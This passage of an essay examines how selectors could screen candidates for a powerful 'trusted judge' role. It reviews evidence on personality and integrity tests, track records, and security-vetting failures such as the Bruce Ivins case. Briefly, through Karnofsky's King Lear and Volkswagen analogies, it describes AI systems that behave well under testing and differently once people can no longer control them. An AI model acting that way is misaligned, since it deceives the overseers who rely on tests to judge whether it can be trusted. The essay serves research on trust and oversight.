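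Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, call the new ranking "flawed and misleading". Their main reason is that it corrects some methods for range restriction and not others, so an apparent difference between two methods may come from the corrections. This is a good reason not to read much into small differences in the table. The criticism matters less for choosing a judge, because even the old figures leave a lot of room for error. At 0.51, the top scorer of 100 would be below average about 7% of the time.

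Recent studies have found even lower validities for ability tests. Sackett, Demeke and colleagues (2023) combined 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and found an average validity of 0.22 after corrections. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability*, examined 649 results from four periods and also found a steep fall in validity. They attribute it to education making applicants for a given job more alike. Shortlisting eminent people would create the same problem. If selectors had already used a test with a validity of 0.42 to remove the lower-scoring half of the candidates, its validity among the rest would be only about 0.27.

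*Selection tests work better than we think they do* argues that tests may predict job performance better than the published figures suggest. Most studies judge a test by how well it predicts managers' ratings, which only partly reflect how well people work. But for a trusted judge there are no ratings, so selectors could not tell whether their test had a validity of 0.4 or zero.

### One appointment that nobody can reverse

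A test with modest validity can still be very useful to a large employer. Suppose a firm uses a test with a validity of 0.3 and hires the 1,000 top scorers from 10,000 applicants. On average, its recruits will be about half a standard deviation better than the average applicant, and with so many recruits the firm can be almost certain of getting close to that result. It can also dismiss the worst recruits and compare test scores with job performance to improve the test for next year.

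The selectors choose only one judge, so they can't offset a bad choice with good ones. If that judge becomes a ruler who can't be removed, they will also discover their mistake too late to act on it. A 0.2% risk of appointing a dangerous judge is small for one appointment, but if a hundred organisations each took that risk independently, the chance of at least one dangerous appointment would be about 20%.

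The more harm a bad judge could do, the smaller the risk of choosing one has to be. In the hypothetical lottery described earlier, 1% of people would create Hell and the rest would create Heaven. Hell was 100 times as bad as Heaven was good, so making a random person ruler had an expected value of −0.01. If everyone first took the test that catches 80% of dangerous people and wrongly rejects 10% of the rest, the expected value would rise to about +0.77, making the test well worth giving. But if 20% of people would create Hell, the expected value would be about −4.3 even with the test, and the selectors should appoint nobody.

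If other people could instead remove a cruel ruler in time to prevent nine-tenths of the harm, the value in the second group would rise from −4.3 to about +0.4. To get the same rise from testing alone, the selectors would need a test where passing cut the odds of danger by a factor of more than 40, instead of 4.5.

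## Personality screening and the dark triad

Selectors who want to keep out malicious candidates can start from decades of psychological research measuring the traits that lead people to exploit or hurt others. Most of this research concerns narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, which Delroy Paulhus and Kevin Williams named the dark triad in 2002. Adding sadism makes the dark tetrad. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020), an essay about keeping dangerous people out of power, describes the four traits roughly as follows.

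- Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance, with an excessive need for admiration.
- Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate and deceive people for one's own ends, without caring whether this is wrong.
- Psychopathy combines callousness and a lack of guilt with boldness, impulsiveness and antisocial behaviour.
- Sadism is pleasure in other people's suffering.

These traits come in degrees. Many people flatter their boss or enjoy seeing a politician they dislike suffer a minor mishap. Althaus and Baumann reserve the word "malevolent" for people with very high levels of at least some of the traits. There is no natural cutoff between those people and everyone else, so selectors would have to choose one.

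The traits also overlap. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior*, O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2012) found correlations, corrected for measurement error, of 0.30 between Machiavellianism and narcissism, 0.51 between narcissism and psychopathy, and 0.59 between psychopathy and Machiavellianism. In 2018 the psychologist Morten Moshagen and colleagues proposed that all the dark traits share a common core, the D factor, much as different mental tests seem to share a factor of general intelligence. Someone high in D pursues their own interests at other people's expense, or even harms people for the sake of it, and holds beliefs that justify doing so. Helen, the philosopher who can find a respectable argument for whatever she wants, has no taste for cruelty and would probably score low on a test of sadism, but she fits the description of D much better.

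### How the tests work

Most of the tests are questionnaires on which people rate how strongly they agree with statements. The Short Dark Triad, by Daniel Jones and Paulhus, has 27 statements, nine for each trait. Agreeing that "Most people can be manipulated" raises the score for Machiavellianism, "People see me as a natural leader" raises it for narcissism, and "Payback needs to be quick and nasty" raises it for psychopathy. Older questionnaires usually cover one trait at greater length, and some of their items are less obvious. O'Boyle and colleagues cite a psychopathy inventory on which people lower their score by saying they have had painfully intense crushes.

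Moshagen and colleagues have written several questionnaires for D, the shortest with 16 statements. More than 37,000 people in over 30 countries have answered it for research. Nearly 17% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them, and about 12% disagreed that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable. Some may have been joking, or thinking of one particular person. But if so many people will admit to a little malice, selectors shouldn't assume that it is rare.

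The Honesty-Humility scale measures sincerity, fairness, modesty and lack of greed, which are roughly the opposite of the dark triad traits. It is part of the HEXACO model, in which Michael Ashton and Kibeom Lee divide personality into six broad dimensions. A typical statement is "I would never accept a bribe, even if it were very large." Selectors need to know something close to this about Samuel, the accountant who has always needed two other signatures on his cheques, but Samuel doesn't know it either. He can sincerely predict that he would refuse the bribe, and his prediction would be scored as a fact about his character.

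The psychologist Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist relies less on what people think of themselves. A trained examiner interviews the person, compares the answers with official records, and scores each of 20 items 0, 1 or 2. In North America, examiners usually count a total of 30 or more out of 40 as psychopathy.

### Dark traits at work

Most of the evidence on whether these scores predict bad behaviour comes from ordinary workplaces. O'Boyle and colleagues combined 245 samples, with 43,907 people, from research reported between 1951 and 2011. They examined how the dark traits relate to job performance and to misconduct such as theft, sabotage and abuse of colleagues.

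| Trait | Misconduct studies (people) | Correlation with misconduct | The same, corrected | Correlation with job performance, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | 9 (2,708) | 0.35 | 0.43 | −0.03 |
| Machiavellianism | 13 (2,546) | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.07 |
| Psychopathy | 27 (6,058) | 0.06 | 0.07 | −0.10 |

The corrected figures estimate how strong the link would be if psychologists could measure both the trait and the behaviour without error. Selectors would have to use a real questionnaire, which measures the trait imperfectly, so they should expect a link closer to the uncorrected figures.

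Narcissism looks like a useful predictor of misconduct, but O'Boyle and colleagues' estimate rests on nine studies whose results vary widely. They estimate that the correlation lies between 0.03 and 0.66 in the middle 80% of settings. Narcissists in positions of authority also did somewhat worse work than narcissists without authority, though the team warns that this effect may be too small to matter in practice.

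Psychopathy hardly predicts misconduct in these data, which is surprising because psychologists define the trait partly by antisocial behaviour. The most likely reason is that many of the psychopathy samples consisted of police officers, soldiers and prison guards, and the link was weaker among people with authority. O'Boyle and colleagues suggest that psychopathic people who rise in an organisation may be better at controlling their impulses. They also suggest that such people may do kinds of harm that the usual measures leave out. For example, a callous police officer might provoke a suspect and then use force, rather than steal from the office. If the second explanation is right, research on workplace misconduct underestimates the harm psychopathy does in the jobs that most resemble the role of trusted judge.

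When the team put all three traits into one equation, psychopathy seemed to reduce misconduct. They think this is probably a statistical artefact, of a kind that can arise when a weak predictor overlaps heavily with stronger ones. The equation accounts for 28% of the variation in misconduct after corrections, which is impressive for a personality test. But selectors could easily build the artefact into a screening test by copying the equation, and the test would then rate candidates more favourably for being psychopathic.

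Psychopathy is also only weakly related to leadership. Landay, Harms and Credé (2019), in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?*, combined 92 samples and found that people with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely than others to become leaders, but slightly less effective as leaders. These tendencies had a moderate negative correlation with transformational leadership, a style in which leaders inspire their staff and help them develop. Men with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely than other men to become leaders and slightly more effective, while women with these tendencies were less effective than other women and about as likely to become leaders.

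Landay and colleagues concluded that concern about psychopathic leaders may be overblown, and Credé told Iowa State University (2018) that there was no evidence of psychopaths filling every executive suite. But Landay and Harms, discussing the same results, also wrote that organisations are failing to screen out male leaders with psychopathic tendencies. Both conclusions seem right. On average, leaders score slightly higher than other people on psychopathic tendencies, and they would score clearly lower if organisations were screening well. Selectors therefore can't assume that a candidate in a high position has already passed some informal test of character.

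### Integrity tests

Employers who worry about theft often give applicants an integrity test. Some ask directly about past thefts and attitudes to stealing, while others look like ordinary personality questionnaires. *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1993) combined 665 validity coefficients, based on 576,460 data points. It estimated that the tests predict supervisors' ratings of job performance with a validity of 0.41, which would make them about as good as a structured interview.

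Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, reached a much lower figure. From 104 studies they estimated a validity of 0.15 for job performance and 0.32 for misconduct. The validity for misconduct was 0.42 when employees reported their own, but only 0.11 when other people reported it and 0.15 when the researchers used employee records.

This gap probably arises because thieves tend to be as candid on the survey as they are on the test. A thief who admits on the test that stealing is sometimes all right will probably also admit on the survey to having stolen, so the test appears to have identified him correctly. If he lies on both, the study counts him as an honest man who was correctly passed. Surveys therefore make the test look more valid than it is, while records make it look less valid because they omit thefts that nobody noticed.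 The true validity may lie somewhere in between.

The difference matters in practice. Suppose selectors reject the worse-scoring half of their candidates to try to remove the 5% who would behave worst. Rejecting half at random would remove about 50% of that worst group. If scores and behaviour both follow bell curves, selecting by score would remove about 62% of the group with a validity of 0.15, and about 83% with a validity of 0.42.

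Van Iddekinge and colleagues also found that the validity of integrity tests for predicting job performance averaged 0.27 in studies by the tests' publishers and 0.12 in studies by other people. In *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"*, Harris, Jones and colleagues (2012) replied that the analysis had confirmed a meaningful link between the tests and misconduct, and that its cautious conclusions came from its limited scope. In *Integrity tests predict counterproductive work behaviors and job performance well*, Ones, Schmidt and Viswesvaran (2012) objected that the analysis used only part of the available data and included scales that were not integrity tests. Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012) answered that the critics had misunderstood them, and that they had chosen studies to suit their question of how well the tests predict individuals' behaviour.

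The selectors don't need to settle the argument about job performance, because they are more interested in misconduct. *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1992), a technical report for the US Navy from the more optimistic side of that argument, notes that studies of existing employees may overestimate how well the tests work in real selection. This warning matters to the selectors because applicants have more reason to lie than employees who already have the job, and few jobs could give them more reason than this one.

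### The case for a test that nobody can fool

Althaus and Baumann want researchers to develop "manipulation-proof" measures of malevolence, tests that a clever and dishonest candidate could not easily cheat on. Their argument begins with dictators. According to his minister Albert Speer, Hitler repeatedly watched a film of men being hanged for plotting to kill him. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torture, and Mao enjoyed watching it. Althaus and Baumann believe such people often reach power, partly because they want it so badly, and fear that one of them could use advanced AI and uploading to rule forever.

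Althaus and Baumann admit that the historical evidence is shaky, because historians may look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm and overlook the same signs in leaders who did good. They also accept that ideologies have plausibly shaped history more than leaders' personalities have. But they point out that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and caused far less harm. This is a fair argument for screening a sole ruler, whose temper decides what happens to other people, but a weaker one for screening an adviser whose temper can only affect what he recommends.

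Althaus and Baumann write that many people suspected what Hitler and Stalin were like, but nobody could prove it, and anyone who said it aloud risked reprisals and sounded like a slanderer. With a test that everybody trusted, people would have known the result and known that others knew it too, which would have made it easier to act together. However, the test would have had to be established before the future dictator had any influence over the examiners.

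The argument for screening is strongest for uploading. Althaus and Baumann think it would be crucial to screen the first people to be emulated, because their emulations could have great power over what followed. If one person is copied a million times, a single test covers every copy. It would therefore be reasonable to spend months on each candidate, and the price of a brain scanner (between $0.3 million and $3 million) would be trivial. Competition might later favour more ruthless emulations, so screening the first ones would not be a permanent solution. Althaus and Baumann would also screen the "human-in-the-loop" in plans such as iterated distillation and amplification, which trains increasingly capable AI systems on human feedback. If a jury or parliament gave the feedback, they would want its members screened too.

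Little seems to have come of the proposal so far. *Risks from malevolent actors*, a short profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, repeats the case for better measures and adds that 80,000 Hours knows of very little work on the topic. Psychologists have kept improving their questionnaires for D, but these still depend on truthful answers. Althaus and Baumann suggest that the topic is neglected because the research would be difficult and expensive, because a ruthless negotiator may be useful to his company or party, and because most people overrate their ability to recognise a bad character.

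### Liars and patient people

Anyone who wants the role can see that agreeing with "payback needs to be quick and nasty" would be unwise. Psychologists can disguise what an item is for, as with the question about crushes, but a serious candidate could look up the scoring. Some people also don't have to lie. A man who believes that only he can save the world, and that his critics are fools, may sincerely deny that he thinks too highly of himself.

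A very strict pass mark on the questionnaire would reject some honest candidates and keep practised liars, as it would with the polygraph. If Maria, who runs the hospice, were asked whether she had ever wanted to hurt someone, she might think of the man who invented a sick daughter and answer yes, while a practised liar would answer no to everything. It would be better to use the questionnaire only to exclude people with very high scores, since someone who admits to enjoying other people's pain while applying to govern them is probably telling the truth. A spotless score should not count in a candidate's favour.

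Tests of behaviour might be harder to fake. Some psychologists have tried to infer personality from how people perform a task, without telling them which trait the task measures. After what they call a cursory reading of the literature, Althaus and Baumann concluded that the few existing tests of this kind seem to have low validity.

The Psychopathy Checklist is harder to cheat on than a questionnaire, because the examiner can check the candidate's answers against records. But it is better suited to detecting psychopathy in criminals than in statesmen. Eight items concern traits such as grandiosity, manipulativeness and lack of guilt, and most of the rest concern impulsiveness, a disorderly life and a history of offending. Someone with full marks on those eight and none on the others would score 16, well below the usual cutoff of 30. Althaus and Baumann think such a person is probably more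 dangerous than one who scores highly on everything, because a callous person with good self-control can avoid prison and wait for an opportunity.

Making a test better at predicting workplace misconduct could make this problem worse. PsyPost's *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance* describes a meta-analysis in which the harmful effects of psychopathy came mostly from its impulsive, antisocial side (secondary psychopathy) rather than its cold, manipulative side (primary psychopathy). O'Boyle and colleagues mention a study which found that Machiavellians who cared about keeping their power were more conscientious and committed less misconduct of most kinds. A test tuned on office misconduct would mainly catch impulsive people and would miss someone prepared to behave well for thirty years to get the role.

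Selectors could drop the items about impulsiveness and score only the cold side of psychopathy, but researchers know least about patient and controlled psychopaths, who seldom have a reason to see a therapist and seldom end up in prison. Estimates of how common psychopathy is also depend on the test. Sanz-García and colleagues estimated in 2021 that 4.5% of adults are psychopaths when they pooled results from every kind of test, but only 1.2% when they used the Psychopathy Checklist alone. Selectors therefore can't settle on a base rate until they decide which sort of psychopath worries them.

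### Asking other people, and scanning brains

Candidates can lie about themselves, but they will find it harder to get everyone who knows them to lie too. Landay told Medical Xpress (2018) that organisations should talk to a person's peers, subordinates and supervisors, and not base promotions only on quarterly figures. Subordinates are probably the most useful, because they have seen how the candidate treats people who can't easily answer back. But victims of an abusive boss often find another job instead of reporting the abuse, so selectors should also interview former staff.

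Althaus and Baumann expect reports from other people to be harder to manipulate than self-reports, but still too easy to manipulate. A malevolent person may have charmed his friends and colleagues, and can bribe or pressure others into lying. Even experienced politicians have misjudged such people. Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler for too long. Churchill remarked that Chamberlain had been wrong about Hitler, but didn't think that he himself was wrong about Stalin. President Truman believed that Stalin would stand by his agreements. Althaus and Baumann caution that such remarks may have been diplomacy, and none of the three men had worked for the person he was judging. Still, these cases suggest that selectors should not rely much on a good impression from a few meetings.

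Brain measurements might be the hardest to fake. Electrodes on the scalp or a scanner that tracks blood flow might one day show whether a person feels pleasure, or no distress, at the sight of someone in pain. To build such a test, researchers would need to know how malevolent people's brains differ from other people's, and the obvious people to study are diagnosed psychopaths, who are not typical of those who escape diagnosis. Many neuroscience studies are also too small to give reproducible results. And a lack of distress can have an innocent cause. After years in a hospice, Maria may look at suffering more calmly than most people.

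### The danger of labels

A harmless person who fails the test could be called malevolent for life. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that such errors will happen. They also take seriously the objection that the test judges people on traits they can't change rather than on what they have done. They reply that schools and employers already select for innate traits such as intelligence. They also point to top-secret security clearances, for which investigators may read a candidate's psychiatric records and interview their former spouses and neighbours. Many people think this scrutiny is reasonable when the stakes are high, though not for a routine job.

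This answer seems good enough for choosing a trusted judge. Nobody is entitled to the role, so a rejected candidate loses little as long as the selectors keep the reason private. The selectors might also get more truthful answers if candidates didn't see a slight dark trait as a disgrace.

Political misuse is harder to prevent. Althaus and Baumann fear that governments might falsely brand their opponents as psychopaths, and some existing test items would make this easy. People score higher on one psychopathy inventory if they sometimes question authority figures "just for the hell of it". Selectors who applied this item strictly might end up with a judge who never challenges authority and is easily led by it.

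### What a low score shows

Low scores on several of these tests should make selectors slightly more confident that a candidate isn't malicious. They rule out openly malicious people and some careless ones. But they are weak evidence about any candidate who knew what was at stake, because the patient, dishonest people whom selectors most need to exclude are also the most likely to fake low scores.

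Screening for dark traits might also remove some zealots, since Althaus and Baumann cite several studies in which people with these traits were more willing to support political violence. It wouldn't remove Daniel, though, and selectors who took his low score to mean he was safe might not ask him what he believed.

Selectors also should not prefer whoever has the lowest score. Someone who scores near zero for Machiavellianism may be as trusting as Maria. Beyond a certain point, a lower score may only mean that the judge is easier to exploit.

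The most informative score might come from a questionnaire that the candidate filled in long before anyone considered her for the role, when she had no reason to lie. Althaus and Baumann say that dark traits seem relatively stable over a lifetime, so answers she gave at twenty for a psychology experiment should still be some evidence about her at fifty. Few candidates will have such a score on file, though.

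## What a track record shows

Few candidates have an old questionnaire on file, but selectors can find out a good deal about any candidate's past. Past conduct seems better evidence than a questionnaire, mainly because it is harder to fake. Anyone can tick the right box in a second, but Samuel built his record by keeping honest accounts for thirty years. Other people also saw some of what he did, so the selectors don't have to rely on his word alone. In the hiring estimates described earlier, scored questions about a person's past also predicted performance better than tests of conscientiousness did.

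A track record is most useful when the person will keep doing the same kind of work. A surgeon's last five hundred operations are an excellent guide to her next one, because the work and her reasons for taking care will hardly change, but they are a poor guide to how she would govern a country. A trusted judge's work would be unlike anything a candidate has done before, so selectors have to ask which parts of the candidate's past are most similar to it.

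### Four kinds of record

Most of what appears in a CV or a reference shows that someone can do a job and follow the rules while other people are checking. This helps remove candidates who can't, but observers only see what they know how to look for. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, published on Cold Takes, gives the example of the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean while officials disqualified many of his rivals for doping. More than five years after his last win, investigators concluded that he had used drugs throughout his career.

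Conduct when the person thought nobody would know is better evidence, because neither fear of punishment nor hope of praise can explain it. It is also hard to collect, and selectors will find out about secret wrongdoing more often than secret honesty. If Samuel once stole from the town, the missing money might eventually give him away. If he once found an extra £10,000 in the safe and paid it into the town's account, nobody would have noticed or given him credit. Selectors could set up temptations, such as a lost wallet, but a serious candidate would suspect he was being watched, and the temptation would be small compared with those of the role.

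Personal sacrifices are also hard to fake. Suppose an engineer resigned from a well-paid job rather than sign a false safety report, and then spent two years out of work. Few people would do that for show. But the sacrifice has to be large compared with what the person hoped to gain. A schemer who values the role at £1 billion, and thinks a conspicuous sacrifice would add one in a thousand to her chance of getting it, would be willing to give up as much as £1 million. A sacrifice made before anyone had thought of the role is therefore much better evidence than one made afterwards. Even then, it shows that the person has convictions, but not that those convictions are good. Daniel, the sincere zealot who gives away half his wages, would do better on this measure than almost anyone.

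Some people have also held power and voluntarily given it up. Such cases are rare, but they are directly relevant to whether a judge would hand the role back.

### Cincinnatus and Washington

The standard example is Cincinnatus. In the Roman historian Livy's account, the Senate called him from his farm in 458 BC to serve as dictator, an emergency post with almost unlimited authority for up to six months. He defeated the enemy, resigned after about two weeks and went home. Livy wrote more than four centuries later, and much of the story may be legend.

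We know far more about George Washington. He commanded the American army in the War of Independence, returned his commission to Congress in December 1783 and went home to Mount Vernon. He later served two terms as president and left office in 1797, although no law prevented him from seeking a third.

How much a resignation shows about a man's ambition depends on what an ambitious man would have done in the same position. Suppose a man with no wish to rule would certainly resign, and an ambitious man would resign with probability r. A resignation then multiplies the odds that he is ambitious by r. If seizing power would have been easy, r might be 0.1, and resigning cuts the odds to a tenth. If an attempt would probably have led to his execution, r might be 0.8, and the resignation is hardly evidence.

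By this standard, Cincinnatus proved rather little. His office would have lapsed within months anyway, and the Romans were armed and, by tradition, had driven out their last king about fifty years earlier. Washington had a better opportunity to seize power. In March 1783 some of his officers, angry at going unpaid, circulated anonymous appeals to defy Congress, and he talked them out of it. An ambitious general would probably have let the anger grow, so his response is better evidence about him than his resignation. But most of his soldiers wanted to go home, and he would have had to subdue thirteen states with an army that Congress could not pay.

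Resigning also made Washington the most trusted man in the country, and in 1789 the electors unanimously chose him as president. A schemer with enough foresight might have resigned for that reason. His departure from the presidency in 1797 is harder to explain this way because there was no higher office to win, though he may have left partly because he was 65 and tired. Selectors should be less impressed by someone who gives up a committee chair shortly before applying to be a trusted judge, since they may have done it to help their application.

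Giving up one kind of power also doesn't show that a person would give up every kind. Washington gave up political power, but he owned more than a hundred people as slaves and kept them until he died, leaving instructions in his will to free them. The Roman general Sulla resigned as dictator around 79 BC, but only after he had used his power for what he wanted, which included having hundreds, and perhaps thousands, of his enemies killed.

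People remember Washington and Cincinnatus because they gave up power, which is unusual, so studying only people like them creates survivorship bias. Suppose that 10 out of 100 victorious generals give up power, and that all 10 live modestly. A biographer who studied only those 10 might conclude that modest living strongly predicts giving up power. But if 60 of the other 90 also live modestly, a modest general has only a one in seven chance of giving up power, compared with one in ten for generals as a whole. To learn what predicts giving up power, selectors would also have to study the generals who kept it, including those who had looked promising beforehand.

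Maximilien Robespierre looked very promising in 1791. Admirers called him the Incorruptible. He argued in the French assembly for abolishing the death penalty, and he proposed the rule that barred its members, including himself, from sitting in the next one. Within three years he was a leader of the government that sent thousands of people to the guillotine, and he may well have been sincere throughout.

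### The King Lear problem

Shakespeare's King Lear asks his daughters how much they love him, then divides his kingdom between the two who flatter him. Once he has no power over them, they treat him with contempt. Karnofsky uses the story to explain why AI systems that behave well in tests might not do so once people can no longer control them. The story applies at least as well to people. How a candidate treats the selectors while they can still reject her is weak evidence of how she will treat them once she has power over them.

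The central objection to relying on a track record is that a patient deceiver and an honest person can leave exactly the same one. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 candidates are dangerous, 15 of them impulsive and 5 of them patient. Over twenty years, 14 of the impulsive ones do something bad that other people notice, while the patient ones behave perfectly. Of the 980 harmless candidates, 900 also have spotless records. If the selectors keep only the candidates with spotless records, 6 of the remaining 906 are dangerous, so the risk falls from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 150. But 5 of those 6 are patient deceivers, and waiting another twenty years would not expose them if they kept behaving perfectly.

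Karnofsky compares the problem to the Volkswagen scandal. Volkswagen programmed some of its engines to turn on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. He guesses that regulators caught the company partly because independent testers drove the cars on ordinary roads. Nobody can run an equivalent test on a future ruler, because a trial in which the candidate could really take over would be as dangerous as appointing the candidate.

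Selectors can get a little further by looking at people whom the candidate already has power over. Lear might have learned more from his daughters' servants than from their speeches. A prison governor or head teacher has some control over others, and has held it for thousands of ordinary days. However, prisoners can complain to a court and parents can write to a newspaper, so even these records concern people whom others could punish. (Whether gaining power also changes people who were never pretending is a further question, and experimenters have tried to answer it.)

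The selectors can see CVs and check references, unlike the child in a thought experiment by Ajeya Cotra, which Karnofsky retells. An eight-year-old inherits a company worth $1 trillion and must hire an adult to run it and bring him up. Some applicants want to help, some want to please him, and some want his money. The child also can't tell whether a work trial went well, and the selectors would have the same trouble if an amplified judge gave answers they couldn't follow.

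### How governments vet people for dangerous jobs

Governments have long had to decide whom to trust with secrets and weapons. They grant a security clearance, which is permission to see classified information, after investigating a person's past. The United States also screens people who work with nuclear weapons through its Personnel Reliability Program. According to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025), an official evaluates each nominee using the clearance investigation, personnel and health records, qualifications for the post and an interview. Everyone selected is subject to drug testing, and people in certain command-and-control posts may also face random polygraph tests, despite the polygraph's weaknesses.

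These checks mostly concern conduct that somebody has already noticed, and they only work if people report it accurately. Someone who wants a candidate to leave may write them a glowing reference. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014), by two specialists in nuclear security, describes a case where inaccurate reports hid a serious threat. Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, spent years defending suicide bombers to his colleagues and did his job very poorly, yet all his formal evaluations were positive. Removing him would have been a lot of trouble, and his superiors knew that he was about to move to another base. When investigators discovered that he was writing to a terrorist, they read the evaluations, interviewed nobody who knew him and decided that the messages were research. In 2009 he shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood.

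Good people can also change or come under pressure. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, a trusted employee of many years, stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian plant. In 2004 thieves in Northern Ireland stole £26 million from a bank vault that needed two managers to open it, by taking both managers' families hostage. Bunn and Sagan point out that no background check can stop people from acting to protect their families. A judge whose decisions mattered to everyone would give kidnappers a far stronger motive than a bank manager does.

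### What the vetting of Bruce Ivins missed

Bruce Ivins was a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI eventually concluded that Ivins had sent them, but he died of an overdose in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. A federal judge then authorised a panel of nine experts, most of them psychiatrists, to examine his sealed medical records.

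Ivins's observed record was good. He juggled at children's parties and wrote funny poems for departing colleagues, according to CBS News' *Panel: Security Probe Missed Clues in Anthrax Case* (2011). *Insider Threat Behaviors in the Anthrax Mailings of 2001*, by the panel's chairman, the psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff (2023), adds that colleagues liked him and that he received the Defense Department's highest award for civilians in 2003. But in secret he had repeatedly broken into buildings without getting caught, as The Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* reported, including houses of a sorority he had been obsessed with since a member turned him down. In 2000 his therapist stopped treating him because she feared he might kill someone.

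The panel concluded that Ivins already had a long psychiatric history when the laboratory hired him in 1980, and that this would have disqualified him from a clearance if officials had known about it. They could easily have found out, because although he left important facts off his annual medical forms, he had signed several waivers allowing officials to see his records. He also named a psychiatrist he had seen about a year before he was hired, but investigators neither interviewed her nor read her notes. NTI's *Risky Business* describes how he wrote question marks beside questions about depression and multiple personality, and nobody asked him what they meant. Nobody read the letters his therapists sent, because they were long and hard to decipher.

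His doctors were part of the problem too. The blogger Ed Lake (2012) quotes the panel's findings in *Mar. 25, - Mar. 31, 2012 Discussions*. Several people who treated Ivins before 2001 didn't know that he had a clearance, and would have advised against it. The psychiatrist who treated him from 2000 onwards continued to support his access to anthrax even after recommending that he be hospitalized against his will. The panel therefore recommended that clinicians with no connection to an employee should decide whether he is fit for sensitive work. Selectors should be similarly careful with a candidate's friends, who may be the least able to judge her even if they know her best.

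Not everyone accepts that Ivins was guilty. A National Academies committee did not assess his guilt but found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from, according to KUNC's *FBI Faulted for Overstating Science in Anthrax Case* (2011). Saathoff had also advised the FBI on its investigation before he chaired the panel, and a commentary in The Hospitalist warned that such double roles can bias an expert's opinion.

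Whether or not Ivins was guilty, the vetting failed by its own standards, since officials had the right to see disqualifying information and didn't look. It is less clear what that information would have predicted. If Ivins was innocent, proper vetting would have excluded a scientist who never attacked anyone with anthrax. Even if he was guilty, a psychiatric history would have been a poor predictor, since many people have one and hardly any of them commit such attacks. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), no member of the panel believed that a bioterrorist profile exists.

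Famous failures mislead in much the same way as famous successes. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of people who had sabotaged their employers' computer systems, which found that 97% of them had worried a supervisor or colleague beforehand. Selectors need to know how many employees who worry their supervisors or colleagues go on to commit sabotage. Saboteurs are rare, so most of these employees are probably harmless, like most people who fail a polygraph.

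### What continuing review adds

A single check can only find what is already in someone's past. When the military gave Ivins a clearance in September 2004, it did not require periodic reinvestigation, and it introduced that requirement only in 2009, the year after he died. By contrast, the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) requires officials to observe certified staff frequently and consistently. Staff must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability, and must consent to reviews of their medical, police, employment and credit records. If someone has been away from routine observation, an official may interview them again or order another drug test.

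Officials can suspend people from nuclear duties without starting permanent removal, and can reinstate them once the reason for removal has gone. This makes it easier to act on a mild worry, and gives staff less reason to hide one. A doctor can recommend suspending a victim of sexual assault without telling the official why. A trusted judge would need a similar arrangement, because she might not admit to a month of confused thinking if she would lose the role forever by doing so.

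Repeated reviews also give officials more chances to catch a dangerous person. If each yearly review has a 20% chance of catching one, and the reviews' errors are independent, ten reviews would catch about 89% of dangerous people. But if half of those people know how to satisfy the reviewers every time, ten reviews would catch only about 45%, and no number of reviews would catch more than half.

Experienced insiders are the most likely to know how to avoid detection. Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Moscow, worked in counterintelligence. He searched the FBI's database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him, and avoided transfers that would have required a polygraph test. Colleagues also don't always report what they see. Sharif Mobley, whom the authorities in Yemen later arrested for alleged involvement with al-Qaeda, worked at five American nuclear power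 plants and spoke openly about holy war, but none of his fellow union members seems to have told anyone.

For a judge who only gives advice, continuing review could work much as it does for nuclear staff, and the reviewers could stop consulting her if they became worried. Fast-running copies of her would need reviews several times a day, since years of their time could pass in a single day. If she became a sole ruler, the reviewers might still notice that she had changed, but they would need her permission to remove her.

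## Whether screening predicts conduct once power arrives

Whether any test can predict how a judge will behave in office depends on why powerful people so often behave badly. The historian Lord Acton wrote that "power tends to corrupt", and people who quote him may have any of three explanations in mind.

- Power changes people. A decent person takes office, and having power makes them worse.
- Power reveals people. They were always willing to behave badly, and office gives them the chance.
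- Power attracts the corruptible. People who would abuse an office are keener than others to get it.

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, use a simple model of temptation that helps to separate these explanations. A leader who takes more than people consider fair gains money, but pays a psychological cost for breaking the norm, and he takes it if the gain is larger than the cost. Their model leaves out punishment, which matters a great deal in real life. With punishment added, a person abuses a position if

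g > c + s

where g is what they would gain, c is what it would cost their conscience, and s is the punishment they expect.

If power reveals people's character, it raises g and lowers s but doesn't change c. If power changes their character, it lowers c, as Bendahan and colleagues assume. If power attracts the corruptible, people with a low c apply more often, whether or not power affects anyone's character.

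Selectors should hope that power only reveals c, because the candidate's c would then already exist and a good enough test could measure it. Measuring it would still be difficult because s is large in ordinary life. Samuel's two extra signatures would keep almost any accountant honest, so his thirty years of honest accounts are weak evidence about his c.

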